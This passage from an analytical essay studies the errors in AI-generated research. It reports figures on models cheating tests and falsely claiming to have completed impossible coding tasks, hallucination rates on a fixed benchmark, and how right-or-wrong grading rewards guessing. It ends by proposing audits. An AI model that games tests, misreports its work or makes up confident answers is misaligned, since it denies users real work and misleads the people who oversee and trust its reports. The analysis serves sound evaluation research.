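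For filtering research, cheating should count as failure, since the user doesn't get the work they asked for. It is arguably worse than an ordinary failure because the output passes the check. Excluding the runs where the system cheated is also misleading, unless it would have succeeded on those tasks as often as on the others. Systems are probably more likely to cheat when they are stuck, so excluding those runs would probably overstate their success rate.

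Impossible tasks measure this behaviour most clearly, because the only honest result is to report failure. Bowkis and colleagues cite two figures for impossible coding tasks from system cards, the reports that developers publish about tests of their models. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, according to Anthropic's April 2026 card. GPT-5.5 falsely reported having completed the task in 29% of samples, according to OpenAI's 2026 card.

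These numbers don't show which model is more honest. A model can cheat and admit it, or not cheat and still falsely claim to have finished. Both models also have successors, which may behave better or worse.

In the Anthropic study, the researchers confirmed cheating in only 2.4% of attempts at possible tasks, so the figures above do not mean that a third of all finished work is fake. Bowkis and colleagues observe that such behaviour seems to get worse as tasks get harder. If 5% of the tasks people assign are impossible and a system falsely claims to have finished 29% of those, these false claims make up about 1.5% of its reports. If people become more ambitious and 20% of the tasks are impossible, the share rises to 5.8%, even though the system hasn't changed.

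### Factual errors on a fixed set of questions

Factual questions show more clearly whether errors become rarer on a fixed task. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025. It has 6,000 expert-level questions in fields such as law, health and engineering, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding*. A model gains a point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer and gets nothing for declining. The net score runs from −100 to 100.

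The net score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so subtracting a model's net score from its accuracy gives its percentage of wrong answers. In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model, with 57% right and a net score of 20, so it got about 37% wrong. On a later version of the leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate, with 67% right and a net score of 43, so it got about 24% wrong.

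Within months, the share of the most accurate model's answers that were wrong fell by about a third, from 39% to 26% if partial answers are ignored.

Most of the improvement came from greater knowledge. When GPT-5.5 didn't give a right answer, it gave a wrong one about 86% of the time instead of declining or answering in part. Fable 5.1 still did so about 73% of the time. Artificial Analysis calls this the hallucination rate, and it can be very low even in a model with little knowledge. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate on the later leaderboard, 1%, presumably because it declined nearly every question it couldn't answer correctly.

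In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, so newer scores can't be compared with these. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) does, however, allow a comparison between two current models. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Fable 5.1 has a net score of 46 but is the most accurate, at 68%. The rest of the table follows from those figures, with rounding:

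| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Declined or partly right | 10% | 37% |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 1 point | 46 | 54 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 3 points | about 2 | about 45 |

Fable 5.1 scores higher than Carbon on accuracy, but it also gives nearly five times as many wrong answers, so Carbon would be much safer for a reader who can't check the answers.

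Leaked questions seem unlikely to explain much of the progress, even though 10% of the original set was public. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions of the new version differed by an average of only 0.2 points.

Recalling facts is a small part of research, and these results can't show whether an experiment's conclusion follows from its data, but they apply fairly directly to references. Kalai and colleagues have a theory of which facts models get wrong, based on a connection between writing a true statement and recognising one. Roughly, after its first stage of training, a model will produce errors at least twice as often as it misjudges whether a given statement is valid.

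This predicts that models will make few spelling errors, because spelling follows patterns, but many errors about birthdays, which follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

Models have been notorious for inventing references, though by that reasoning they should get them mostly right, because authors mention their papers in many places. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the work, that a neural network is a worse place to store titles than a database. A larger model might therefore keep inventing references that a small one with a search tool would get right.

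### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

The theory covers only the first stage of training, and developers try to remove false statements later. In the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues argue that these efforts fall short because of how people grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else. If a model has a probability p of being right, a guess earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing scores better whenever p is above zero.

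Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. The first model declines to answer those 40 and scores 60. The second guesses and on average scores 68, with 32 wrong answers. A developer choosing by accuracy would pick the second model, even though it makes up answers when it doesn't know them.

The obvious solution is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs L points, the average score from answering is p − (1 − p)L. This is above zero only if

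**p > L / (1 + L)**

To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, set the right-hand side equal to t and solve for L:

**L = t / (1 − t)**

A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, 0.75 gives 3 and 0.9 gives 9. (The 2025 paper mistakenly prints 2 for 0.75, and the 2026 version has 3.) With a penalty of 3, a model with 80% confidence in its answer gains 0.2 points on average by answering, while one with 70% confidence loses 0.2. In the example, the cautious model would keep its 60 points and the guesser would end up with −28.

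A penalty of 3 suits a reader whom a false result harms three times as much as a true one helps, according to the previous section's rule for trusting a paper. Grading a system this way would give it an incentive to withhold results that such a reader shouldn't use.

Kalai and colleagues also want the question to include the penalty for a wrong answer. Without it, the model has no information about how cautious to be, and the right level of caution differs between an exam and a safety report. They call a test that includes its scoring rules an open rubric.

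To show what accuracy alone does to a useful safeguard, they ran four leading models on 4,326 factual questions. The safeguard had a model answer twice, compare its answers and decline if they disagreed. The questions in this comparison didn't mention any scoring rule, and the shares of wrong answers follow from the published scores:

| Model | Right, without and with safeguard | Wrong, without and with safeguard |
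|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The safeguard removed at least a third of every model's wrong answers, and about two thirds for three of the models. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would leave it out. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in each question, the safeguard improved the score under every penalty they tried. With no penalty, the instructions were never to decline, so the safeguard chose the better of the two answers instead.

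The experiment gives good evidence that grading on accuracy discourages one way of reducing errors. It gives weaker evidence that grading explains why models make things up, because it didn't train any models under a different grading rule.

A research system has a similar problem when it must submit a paper whatever it finds, as in the shadow evaluations, because it can't decline to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions can't be answered, but that models can avoid false answers by declining.

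### Whether evaluations have changed

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench, graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit but may still rate "I don't know" below a decent answer that contains a false statement. In a 2026 article, they again found that the vast majority of popular evaluations use right-or-wrong grading.

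Some evaluations do penalize errors. AA-Omniscience deducts a point for each wrong answer, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 0.5. Kalai and colleagues mention that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score" with the same rule. Artificial Analysis also runs a test of legal work that gives a document no credit if it contains a material false statement, even if it meets every other criterion.

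These changes discourage false statements, but they differ somewhat from the proposal by Kalai and colleagues, who wanted the best-known existing tests to state penalties for wrong answers. They reasoned that a separate test for hallucination has little influence when developers compete on all the others.

Stating a penalty may not be enough. In the 2026 article, the four leading models declined more often as the threshold rose, but they were still so overconfident at penalties of 3 and 9 that each would have scored higher by declining every question.

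The 12 small models Moon tested, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, responded strongly to being given the option to abstain but hardly to the threshold. Adding a line that told them to reply with either an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased the share, but it fell by less than one percentage point.

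They did little better when Moon told them the probability that an answer was correct. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they averaged 0.037. Ignorance of their own reliability therefore can't fully explain why they didn't apply the rule.

He also had a program decide whether to answer, based on the model's estimate that its answer was right. The program first adjusted these estimates using questions with known answers. This worked well at a threshold of 0.5 when those questions came from the same set as the test questions. When he adjusted the estimates on one set of trivia questions and used them on another, the method did worse at 0.75 than offering the model a chance to abstain. Moving from trivia to research would be a much bigger change of subject. Larger models may follow thresholds better, as the four leading ones seem to, but a high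 rate of "I don't know" is poor evidence that a model abstains on the questions it would get wrong.

### What would settle the question

If slop is just weak work, successive systems should produce fewer flawed papers, and a fixed check should keep catching a similar share of them. But if training makes errors harder to detect, the same check should miss a growing share. None of the evidence so far tests this, because it covers the errors systems make and not the ones reviewers miss.

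Researchers could test whether errors become rarer by giving several generations of systems the same research problems, keeping the reviewers and their instructions the same, and then auditing the papers much more thoroughly than the reviewers did. The test needs to use flaws the systems made themselves, not planted ones.

The choice of which papers to audit matters a lot. Suppose auditors examine only accepted papers and want to distinguish a residual error rate of 4.3% from one of 6.6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, they would need about 1,600 papers from each generation, which would take more than 50,000 hours of expert time at 16 hours a paper.

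Auditing a random sample of papers before the reviewers' decisions are applied would take far less work and make the study feasible. Detecting a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 60% takes about 20 flawed papers from each generation. If the error rates are 30% and 10%, auditors would need to check roughly 67 and 200 papers to find them. The estimate of residual error would still be rough, and a smaller rise in the miss rate would take more papers to detect.

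A second sample should come from the work people assign, with a record of how long each task would take a person and whether anyone could have completed it. This would show whether users are offsetting the improvement by assigning harder tasks. Evaluators should also report cheating separately, so that readers can calculate the success rate whichever way they prefer.

On hard-to-supervise tasks, the auditors may share the reviewers' blind spots, so the best remaining measure is how often later work overturns accepted results. Researchers could start recording these reversals now, along with the system that produced each result and the date someone found the flaw. Newer results will look better at first because people have had less time to refute them, so a fair comparison has to allow the same number of years for refuting each generation's results.
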